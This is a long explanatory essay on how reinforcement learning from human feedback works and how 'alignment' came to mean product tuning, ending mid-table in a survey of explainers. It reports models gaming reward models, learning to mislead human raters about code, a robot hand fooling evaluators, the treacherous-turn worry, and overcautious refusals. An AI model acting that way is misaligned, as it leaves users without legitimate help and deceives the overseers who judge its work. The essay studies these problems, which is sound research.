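# How reinforcement learning from human feedback was explained to machine learning practitioners, and what they came to believe

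## The training method and the three aims it was said to serve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two or more answers to the same request and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that score well. The method came out of research on AI safety. Most engineers first heard of it at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with it. They learned how the method worked from blog posts, courses, talks and code libraries.

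The method was associated with the word "alignment", which could refer to three different aims. The first is that a model does the task the user asked for. The second is that its answers are useful, honest and inoffensive, and that it refuses harmful requests. The third is that a very capable system does not pursue goals that could cause disaster, even where people cannot check its work. A practitioner here is an engineer, data scientist or applied researcher who builds with machine learning but does not work on AI safety. Did the explanations written for practitioners blur the three aims? If so, where did the blurring begin, and how did it change the way the industry built its products?

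### What a base model does

Every chatbot of this kind starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Training uses an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the internet, and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

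A model like this continues documents. It has no particular tendency to answer questions, because a question on the internet is often followed by another question. Lambert (2026) illustrates this in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by prompting a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, the rights of plant breeders and the weekday on which 2009 began. A tuned version of the same model named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

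Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, also compared the base model, GPT-3, with their tuned model, InstructGPT, on code. They showed each model a short function and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice answers and chose none of them. InstructGPT wrote a fluent explanation, which they admit "isn't quite correct". They also mention that GPT-3 does answer the question about half the time, so it already had some of the ability before tuning but didn't reliably use it on request.

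### The three steps

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of requests, and the model trains on these examples by predicting the next token, as before. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from about 40 contractors. The model learns the question-and-answer format and much of the tone. But each example contains only one acceptable answer, and the data don't indicate which answers are better than others or which to avoid.

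The second step supplies that information by having a person rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a blog post from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and code, explains that people rank answers instead of scoring them because scores vary more from person to person. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking yields many pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine.

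These preference data train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model modified to output a single number instead of text. The reward model exists largely to save money, since reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the language model tries. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook for newcomers, presents it as a way to keep using human preferences in training while asking humans much less often.

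The mathematics rests on an old assumption about comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model: the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Write s_w for the score of the answer the person preferred (the winner) and s_l for the score of the loser. The predicted chance of that choice is σ(s_w − s_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

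−log σ(s_w − s_l)

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a person will prefer the first answer. If the person does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20, and training changes little. If the person prefers the other answer, the gap becomes −1.5 and the predicted chance of that choice is 0.18. The loss is then 1.70, more than eight times as large, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

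The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. More importantly, the formula has no term for whether an answer is true or a program works. Its only data are records of what people preferred, and those records are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the team trained reward models on all but one group of contractors, the models correctly predicted the remaining group's choices about 70% of the time.

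In the third step, the SFT model gets new prompts without example answers. It writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more likely. The usual algorithm in the early years was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps training stable by limiting how much each update can change the model. Unlike in the first step, the model learns from its own replies and from a score for each reply as a whole.

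Reward alone makes a bad target. The reward model has seen only a sliver of the text a language model can write, and on the rest its scores may be badly wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason in a line: the policy (the model in training) may exploit the reward model's errors. The Hugging Face post puts it more vividly, warning of gibberish that fools the reward model into a high score. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the SFT model, and the objective becomes

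reward − λ × KL divergence

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single answer, the usual estimate is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the model in training gives the answer to the probability that the SFT model gives it. The engineers choose the number λ, which sets how heavily training penalizes the model for diverging from the SFT model.

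With λ = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 2.0 and a divergence of 5 scores 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. A second answer with a higher reward of 2.6 but a divergence of 15 scores only 2.6 − 1.5 = 1.1. A divergence of 5 means the model in training has become about 150 times as likely as the SFT model to write that answer, and a divergence of 15 means more than three million times as likely. If λ were below 0.06, the second answer would score higher than the first.

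The penalty slows the exploitation of the reward model but does not stop it. Lambert describes a pattern that recurs across training runs, in which the reward keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers rises, levels off and then falls. He regards this over-optimization as unavoidable because the reward is itself a learned model of something else. The penalty also does little to prevent plausible mistakes. It is large for gibberish, which the SFT model would almost never write, but close to zero for a plausible program with a mistake in it, which is the sort of thing the SFT model does write.

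Lambert calls this recipe canonical. Later versions add more rounds and stages, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The broader term "preference tuning" covers any training on preference data, with or without reinforcement learning.

### Three aims in the repair of one program

Suppose a user pastes in a short Python function that should open only files inside the folder /safedir. It currently opens any file, and the user asks for a fix.

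A base model treats the request as the opening of a document and may continue it with a second person's complaint about the same bug, three more questions, or half a tutorial. After supervised fine-tuning, the model returns the function with a new line that checks that the file path begins with "/safedir". This is instruction-following, the first aim, and for someone building a product it is most of what turns the model from a curiosity into a tool.

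Preference tuning builds on that. Raters who compare two repairs tend to choose the one that also states what was wrong and what has changed, so the model learns to explain its repairs. If a user asks for a malicious version that secretly copies every opened file to a stranger's server, the model declines, provided raters have preferred refusals in similar cases. This is the second aim, helpfulness and harmlessness tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used much the same standard when they defined "aligned" for their own models as helpful, honest and harmless.

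The steps match the aims only loosely. Demonstrations in the first step can include refusals, and comparisons make a model more polite as well as better at following instructions. Whether a model refuses anything depends on what its developers decide to reward. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first during training, and they write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that in most cases they did as the user said, even where that could cause real harm. InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size when instructed to be as biased as possible, so progress on the first aim had made this failure of the second worse.

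Training can just as easily make a model too cautious. In 2023 the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 became known for refusing harmless requests. Lambert reproduces a typical case in which a user asks how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a running program, and gets a lecture on the ethics of ending life. He blames choices about data and deployment more than RLHF itself, which seems right, since the method amplifies whatever the raters and their instructions favour.

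Although these two aims can conflict, both concern a user, a request and an answer that somebody can read, and a company can measure its progress by asking people what they think of the answers. The third aim, alignment against catastrophic risk, concerns a different situation, such as one in which the repair job belongs to a system far better at programming than any of its reviewers. The system maintains the software of a bank or a power grid and makes more changes in a day than the staff could read in a year. The concern is whether it has formed goals that conflict with what its owners want and would use its position to pursue them, which courteous explanations of each change would not show.

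Ouyang and colleagues worked on improving the alignment of existing systems, and they acknowledged that a disadvantage of this approach was that they were "not directly facing alignment problems that occur only when aligning superhuman systems".

### The oversight problem

The repaired function can still read files outside the permitted folder. The new check accepts files in a folder called /safedir_private, because that name also begins with "/safedir". A symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, inside the permitted folder can also point to a file outside it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer in which ChatGPT made the same mistake when asked for such a function.

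A rater checking this answer tries a file from an unrelated folder, sees the function refuse it, reads the clear explanation and approves. A rival answer fixes the remaining flaw, but it takes more lines and she sees no benefit in them, so she ranks it second. Her choice goes into the preference data. If the reward model has correctly given the careful repair 2.0 and the flawed one 0.5, her choice produces a loss of 1.70, and training moves the scores towards her mistake. In the third step, the language model learns to write more repairs that look right but contain the flaw, even though everyone has followed the procedure.

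The oversight problem is that human feedback can reward only what the human judge can evaluate. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI opened their paper by calling RLHF "fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output". They expected models to become so good that even experienced experts would soon be unable to judge their output reliably.

Researchers also tested how well competent people currently find bugs in AI-written code. Contractors planted bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors, from the pool OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, reviewed the code. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent around 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and look things up. AI models trained or prompted to act as critics still caught many more of the planted bugs. The test was harder than spotting ordinary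 mistakes, because the people planting bugs were instructed to choose ones that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless", which may be more worrying for everyday practice.

Missed errors of this sort can be more dangerous than random noise, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well and can find the errors that people don't check for. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on programming problems in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Students in a pilot study had judged programs by running two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Ten students then had ten minutes to decide whether a given program was correct. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs the model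 wrote before this training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards, although the share of programs that worked had barely changed. The wrong programs had also become harder to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code behind those figures and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported what they consider serious bugs. The worst were in a companion experiment on questions about long stories. The training code had cut most of the stories so short that the model could not have known the answer, and the reward model never saw the stories. When they repaired one version of that experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the apparent cheating vanished. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with human judges, but they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the programming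 problems and held answers to a short maximum length, which could by itself encourage dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead the humans. The 18-point rise illustrates that mechanism, but these flaws make it a poor guide to the size of the effect in a well-run laboratory.

This limits how much a well-behaved chatbot can prove. In practice, success on the first two aims means that people looked at the answers and approved of them. Their approval is strong evidence when they can tell a good answer from a bad one. They could not do that with the repaired function, and would have approved of a broken repair as readily as a sound one. The third aim concerns systems that mostly do work people cannot judge. Such a system's ratings would rise whether it was becoming trustworthy or just better at seeming so.

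A chatbot that only answers questions also has little opportunity to cause a disaster, whatever its training has taught it, so a clean record is weak evidence of how it would behave if it were given more power.

The evidence is weak but not worthless. Ouyang and colleagues argued that work with real systems shows what succeeds and what fails, which theory alone had not done. They treated RLHF as one component of a solution that did not yet exist, and pointed out that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems build on it. They also noticed that InstructGPT often followed instructions about code and in foreign languages, although its training had contained very little of either. If models do what people intend even on tasks nobody has supervised, that would help with the third aim. Ouyang's team called for more research on whether this continues to hold as models grow more capable.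 McAleese and colleagues also treated RLHF as one component, and tried to improve the human evaluation it depends on. Contractors who worked with an AI critic wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did by itself.

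## 2015 to 2022: from safety research to a product feature called alignment

The researchers who developed RLHF expected it to fail on work that people cannot judge, and one reason they built it was to get others interested in that failure. Paul Christiano, who worked on the first version at OpenAI in 2017, had been writing about the idea since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to make a powerful AI safe was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He also expected simple versions of this to fail, because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a system might behave well throughout training and then act against its operators too quickly for anyone to stop it. Safety researchers call this sudden change in behavior a treacherous turn.

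Christiano later said that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 were not interested in these difficulties and assumed that training on human judgements would cost too much to work. He set out to remove that objection first.

### Goals that are hard to write down

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. In a video game, the game's score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) started from tasks like scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write the formula. A designer can write a simple formula that roughly captures the task, but the system will often satisfy it without doing what the designer wanted. The paper connected this problem to "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", a concern it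 traced to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others.

OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), described the aim as removing the need for people to write goals by hand, because a slightly wrong goal can produce dangerous behaviour. DeepMind, which collaborated on the work, gave the same reason in *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017). Christiano and colleagues also had a motive besides safety, writing that getting past hand-written rewards would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

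Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that came closer to the goal. A reward model learned from these choices while a game-playing program or simulated robot trained against it. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time. A member of the research team spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a less elegant flip. With 700 choices per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed. The program beat ordinary training at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Q\*bert.

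The most important figures for Christiano's purpose may be in a footnote, which shows that human feedback was affordable. Training on an Atari game took about $25 of computing, and the roughly 5,000 human judgements would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

The team also reported two failures. When they collected all the feedback at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and knocked the ball back and forth indefinitely. People watching could see that this was wrong, so new comparisons during training corrected it. The second failure, which OpenAI published in 2017, was a small example of the oversight problem. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, and evaluators approved because it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the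 scene to help evaluators judge depth. This fix worked because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong.

Christiano hoped to handle harder cases by helping the human judge. In *amplification*, a person breaks a difficult question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and the person's resulting answer is used to train the next, more capable assistant. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner, on the theory that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer alone. Both methods still learn from costly human judgements, so neither could progress much until somebody had made the basic version work. Both also need systems that can argue and explain in words.

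### From robots to summaries

A 2017 attempt with language models looked too weak to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year and wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to debate, put together a larger team in 2018. The team's first results appeared in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2. They called the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective", and the safety part was its link to debate and amplification. In OpenAI's post for a wider audience, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), they wrote that they wanted to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

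The tuned model did well on the easy tasks. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred its cheerful story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. When trained to summarize with 60,000 comparisons, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred the results to summaries written by people, by 96% to 4% on the Reddit posts. The researchers read the same summaries and disagreed. They suspected that hurried raters favored copied sentences because these were quick to check against the source.

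Copying did keep the summaries accurate. Ziegler and colleagues found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the tuned model, compared with 6 of 30 from the untuned model. Still, the tuned model was very good at pleasing its raters without being very good at what the researchers had wanted it to do.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues responded by managing the raters much more closely. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored the raters' rate of agreement with the researchers, which reached 77%. Raters preferred summaries from the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger but trained only on examples, the figure was 43%.

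The team then pushed the training too far on purpose. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* includes one of the most extreme results, a summary of a 28-year-old man's question about whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The reward model gave such text high scores that no person would give it.

Managing raters more closely makes them agree more with researchers, which helps only where the researchers can judge the answer themselves. Stiennon and colleagues knew this, and said that longer-term concerns about misalignment had partly motivated their work and that the mistakes of more powerful systems would probably become "more subtle and safety-critical". In the same passage they called summarizers that make up facts "misaligned", a word researchers had mostly used for machines that did not exist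 yet.

### What "alignment" had meant

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, argued in late 2014 that the field should aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He called this the value alignment problem. In 2016 he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues expressed it as a game between a person and a robot. Both score points for whatever the person values, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to find out. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that their method could be seen as a case of this game in which the person can only state preferences.

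The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of superhuman AI, adopted the word around the same time. In its research agenda, MIRI called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term more broadly, for the whole subject of building very advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes in the real world.

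Christiano wanted a narrower definition of alignment. Until 2017 he usually used Bostrom's term, "AI control", and he switched to "alignment" after a discussion with people at MIRI. In April 2018 he proposed that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator prefers them to oranges is aligned but mistaken. An AI that tries to help its operator do something terrible is also aligned in this sense, though it would hardly count as aligned in Yudkowsky's.

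Christiano was concerned with powerful systems, but his definition of "aligned" sets no minimum level of power. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) went further, framing the problem as creating agents that behave in accordance with their users' intentions. This framing applies to a superintelligence and also to a program that summarizes Reddit posts. It also shifted the focus from what a system tries to do to how it behaves, which made alignment much easier to measure.

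In July 2021, Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to a product, the code-writing model Codex, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They called a model misaligned if it could do what the user wanted but did something else, and incompetent if it lacked the ability. When they put code with subtle bugs in the prompt, Codex wrote worse code than it did after clean examples, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap grew with the size of the model.

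In the flawed file-access repair, the model is misaligned by this test if it could have written a safe check but imitated the sloppy code around it, but not if it was unable to write a safe one. The Codex team had taken the word "misaligned" from the study of future systems and kept it useful for that study by applying it to a failure that gets worse as models become more able, which people worried about catastrophe would want to track.

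In December 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, offered a simpler test. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they called an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, criteria they chose partly because they are simple and memorable. As Ouyang and colleagues restated them, a helpful model helps the user solve their task, an honest one doesn't fabricate information or mislead, and a harmless one doesn't cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment.

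The word "laboratory" in Askell's title indicates that the assistant was meant for practising on alignment problems before they became dangerous. The three adjectives, "helpful", "honest" and "harmless", don't convey that purpose. They fit on a slide and apply to any chatbot, and a company can pay people to rate answers against them. After ChatGPT appeared, alignment researchers argued over whether using "alignment" for this kind of work had corrupted the word.

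### InstructGPT

OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which let other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. Because GPT-3 was a base model, customers had to write careful prompts to get what they wanted. On 27 January 2022 OpenAI announced that InstructGPT would replace GPT-3 as the API's default model. The preprint of the research paper is dated 4 March.

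Most of the training prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website, and over 96% of the text was in English. OpenAI hired the roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale, a company that supplies human-labelled data, after testing how well they recognized and handled sensitive requests. The contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for the reinforcement learning stage, and trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

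The most quoted result concerns the smallest. Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The other findings were more uneven, as this selection from the paper and the launch post shows:

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Raters' choice between the two 175-billion-parameter models | InstructGPT won 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples |
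| Adding facts that were not in a supplied text | 21% of answers, down from 41% |
| Toxic text after a request to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text without such a request | No advantage |
| Bias, on two standard tests | No significant improvement |
| Sexual or violent content, denigrating a protected group, encouraging abuse | No significant improvement; equally low rates for both |

The gains in instruction-following were large, but the gains in harmlessness ranged from modest to none. The last row comes from a footnote to the launch post, which reasonably explains that customers' ordinary prompts seldom led either model to write harmful content, so there was little to improve. For the same reason, ordinary use could reveal little about whether training had made the model harder to misuse.

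Raters liked the small model's answers to customers' prompts better, but that doesn't show it knew more. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, InstructGPT models generally did a little better than GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which came to symbolize alignment training. It did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of its own size.

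Ouyang and colleagues also changed Anthropic's formula when they measured their models, replacing "honest" with "truthful". To test for honesty, they would have had to compare a model's answers with its beliefs, which they had no way of reading. The choice was sensible, but it left out one of the main worries about very capable AI, that a system might tell people something other than what it believes.

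Training also lowered the model's scores on some academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation between French and English. The team called this an "alignment tax", a phrase Christiano and others had used for the extra expense of building an advanced system that is safe, compared with one that isn't. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning stage recovered most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues argued that a low tax matters because developers may not adopt a technique that makes their models worse at things people care about.

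Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was, at that point, a more cost-effective way to improve models than making them bigger. This presented alignment to companies as an inexpensive way to improve their products.

### How the launch post joined the aims

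More people probably read the announcement than the paper. OpenAI titled it *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), already using "aligning" for the first of the three aims, instruction-following. The opening sentence adds the second. In it, OpenAI wrote that its new models were much better at following users' intentions, and also more truthful and less toxic, thanks to "techniques developed through our alignment research".

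In its post, OpenAI correctly wrote that it was applying its alignment research to a product for the first time, and cited the 2017 and 2020 papers. That research was the work on robots and summaries, which had begun with the worry about catastrophe. But OpenAI didn't mention why researchers had started this work or what they expected to go wrong.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on the internet and not "to safely perform the language task that the user wants", so such models "aren't aligned with their users". This definition is close to the one in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for the same idea. It drops two earlier distinctions. Christiano had asked what a system was trying to do, while OpenAI now judged what it wrote. The Codex team had also separated models that could do a task but didn't from models that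 couldn't. OpenAI now counted any false or toxic answer against alignment, whatever the cause.

OpenAI was frank about the product's faults, warning that the models still made things up and could produce violent or biased text without prompting, and that a model better at following instructions is also easier to misuse. It also said that the training reflected the preferences of its contractors and researchers, who could not speak for everyone. These warnings all concerned instruction-following, helpfulness and harmlessness, and did not cover systems whose work people cannot check.

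OpenAI summarised the faults by saying that the models were "far from fully aligned or fully safe". This wording makes alignment a matter of degree. GPT-3 had little, InstructGPT had more and later models would presumably have more still. A reader who had heard of the catastrophic risks could easily suppose that preventing them meant moving further along the same scale, and that OpenAI had already started.

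### Two fuller statements

In April 2022 Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai and colleagues. They collected data on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In some conversations crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. This exposed a conflict between the two goals that a single overall rating can conceal, since a model can become very harmless by avoiding every sensitive question. Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They also found that the training improved larger models' scores on most standard tests, giving an alignment bonus instead of an alignment tax.

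Anthropic's "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" leaves "honest" out of its title, and its researchers thought other techniques might suit honesty better. An engineer would have learned more from this paper than from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper about how the qualities of a good assistant conflict. Anthropic's paper still described training an assistant as alignment.

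OpenAI gave its clearest account of the difference between aligning its products and aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) on 24 August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. In *Our approach to alignment research*, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described RLHF as the company's main technique for aligning the models it was selling. Aligning these models was easier, they explained, because customers' tasks weren't very hard for people to supervise and the models weren't smarter than people. They did not expect RLHF to be sufficient for AGI, which could do most intellectual work at least as well as humans. They warned that models "might learn to tell our human evaluators what they want to hear".

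Under the plan, OpenAI would train models on human feedback, train other models to help people evaluate answers, and eventually have AI systems do the alignment research. Early results on helping people evaluate answers were encouraging, with people finding 50% more flaws in a model's answers when a model supplied written criticism. The three researchers also listed ways the plan could fail, including one that bears directly on the idea of a single scale: "Aligning AGI likely involves solving very different problems than aligning today's AI systems."

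In that sentence, "aligning" refers to two tasks, described as probably different. The January announcement made no such distinction. In the month that sentence was published, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) used "misaligned" for AGIs that pursue goals people would find very undesirable, with potentially catastrophic results. Ngo also worked at OpenAI, so within one company the word could describe a chatbot that ignores half a request or a machine that might end human control of the future.

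### ChatGPT, and which models used reinforcement learning

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a short announcement that did not contain the words "aligned" or "alignment" (OpenAI, 2022). The announcement described a model that answers follow-up questions, admits mistakes and rejects inappropriate requests. It explained the training in two paragraphs and a diagram of the three steps. The method was the same as InstructGPT's apart from some of the data. Trainers had produced example conversations by playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model.

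OpenAI's list of ChatGPT's limitations is better than its reputation. It said that ChatGPT sometimes gives plausible but wrong answers and that this is hard to fix, partly because during reinforcement learning "there's currently no source of truth". OpenAI attributed the model's wordiness to over-optimization of the reward and to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. An attentive engineer could infer from this that the method rewards whatever impresses the rater. OpenAI didn't discuss what that would mean for a system more capable than its raters.

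The announcement also credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs, among the lessons of earlier products. This was a natural reading of InstructGPT's history, but most of the models that customers had used under that name had no reinforcement learning in their training. OpenAI's documentation for researchers, which it published at about this time and later took down, listed the methods:

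| Model | Available from | Last stage of training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | 2021 | Supervised, on demonstrations that people wrote |
| text-davinci-001 | 2022 | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated model answers |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated model answers |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | Reinforcement learning (PPO) against a reward model |

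OpenAI called the method in the middle two rows FeedME. Contractors scored the model's answers from 1 to 7, and the company trained the model to imitate those that scored 7, along with human-written demonstrations. This method uses human feedback but no reward model, and it leaves lower-scoring answers out of the training data. It still has the oversight problem, because if a rater gives a 7 to the repaired function with the hole in it, that function becomes an example for the model to imitate.

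The January announcement did contain a hint, in a footnote. The main text called RLHF "our core technique" and said that the InstructGPT models were now the default. The footnote said that the deployed versions were trained on the same feedback data, but with a "similar but slightly different training method", and that details would follow. Nearly everyone seems to have missed it, including specialists. One alignment researcher had written at length about strangely repetitive answers from text-davinci-002 and attributed them to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects that claim, and in it the researcher regrets having promoted "an attractive hypothesis to the status of decisive fact".

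Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* correctly distinguished text-davinci-003, "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model", from its predecessor. Scale, which sold the human labelling that such training needs, said the purpose was to better align language models "with human instructions". By then a supplier could use "align" in this sense without explaining it.

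For most of 2022, engineers who were impressed by InstructGPT in daily use were seeing the results of supervised training on well-chosen answers, not reinforcement learning. Customers' experience was therefore weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it seemed. In the InstructGPT paper's comparisons, however, raters preferred the results of reinforcement learning to those of supervised training on demonstrations alone. People soon disagreed about how much reinforcement learning had contributed to ChatGPT's success.

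### What these documents supported

Someone who read all of this at the end of 2022 would have had good reason to believe that training on human feedback makes models follow instructions. The effect was large, it held up with raters who had no part in the training, and anyone could confirm it by using the product. The same reader should have concluded that the models had become far more helpful and somewhat more truthful, but not much less harmful unless instructed to be. OpenAI reported the disappointing results itself, although it put one of the most telling in a footnote.

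What practitioners learned about catastrophic risk depended on which documents they read. The research papers mentioned it briefly. In its August statement, OpenAI wrote plainly that RLHF would probably not be enough. In the January announcement, it used the vocabulary of that problem to describe a product that did not address it, and this is the earliest point at which a practitioner was likely to confuse the two. The ChatGPT announcement, which reached by far the largest audience, contained neither the vocabulary nor the warning.

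## December 2022 to 2023: the blog posts and talks that taught RLHF

OpenAI described ChatGPT's training in two paragraphs and a diagram, leaving others to explain how it worked. Hugging Face published "Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)" on 9 December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's release. Four days later Nathan Lambert, one of the post's four authors, taught the same material in a live online lecture. More explainers followed over the next year. An explainer here means a post, talk or article that teaches RLHF to people outside the laboratories that developed it.

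We can tell what an explainer taught about alignment by looking at what the writer says RLHF is for, what they mean by "align", which limits they name, whether they mention the oversight problem or catastrophic risk, and what they suggest readers do next.

The table below gives the answers for seven explainers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the team that developed ChatGPT, lectured at the University of California, Berkeley, on 19 April 2023, and the technology site The Decoder reported the talk in detail. Goldberg (2023), a researcher in language processing, set out Schulman's argument at greater length that month. On 23 May, Karpathy (2023), also a founding member of OpenAI, explained how a chatbot is made to developers at a Microsoft conference in *State of GPT*. Lambert returned to the subject in mid-2023 in his newsletter, Interconnects. Sebastian Raschka, who teaches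 machine learning, published *LLM Training* in Ahead of AI in September. Judging by the research it cites, Cameron Wolfe's *The Story of RLHF* came out around the end of the year or a little later.

These seven posts and talks were chosen by reputation, because reliable audience figures are lacking. All are free, in English, and by people with a following among engineers. The selection also favours careful writers, so if all seven left something out, the average blog post probably did too. But a good point that only one of them made may have reached few people.

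| Explainer | What RLHF is for | What "align" means | Limits named | Oversight problem or catastrophe | Advice to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, December 2022 | Training on human judgement where no formula captures good text | Bringing a model towards "complex human values" | False or harmful output, cost of annotation, disagreement among annotators, little-tested choice of optimizer | Neither | Try the open-source libraries, read the papers, look for better optimizers |
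| Schulman, in The Decoder, April 2023 | Teaching a model when to answer and when to admit doubt | Getting models to do what people want (in an interview) | Rankings hide how much better an answer is; raters lack facts | Oversight, briefly; catastrophe only in the interview | Work on better rewards and on AI help for raters |
| Goldberg, April 2023 | Avoiding a kind of training that teaches models to make things up | Another name for fine-tuning | Cost and weakness of the feedback; models may say "I don't know" too often | Neither | Let a model do the scoring |
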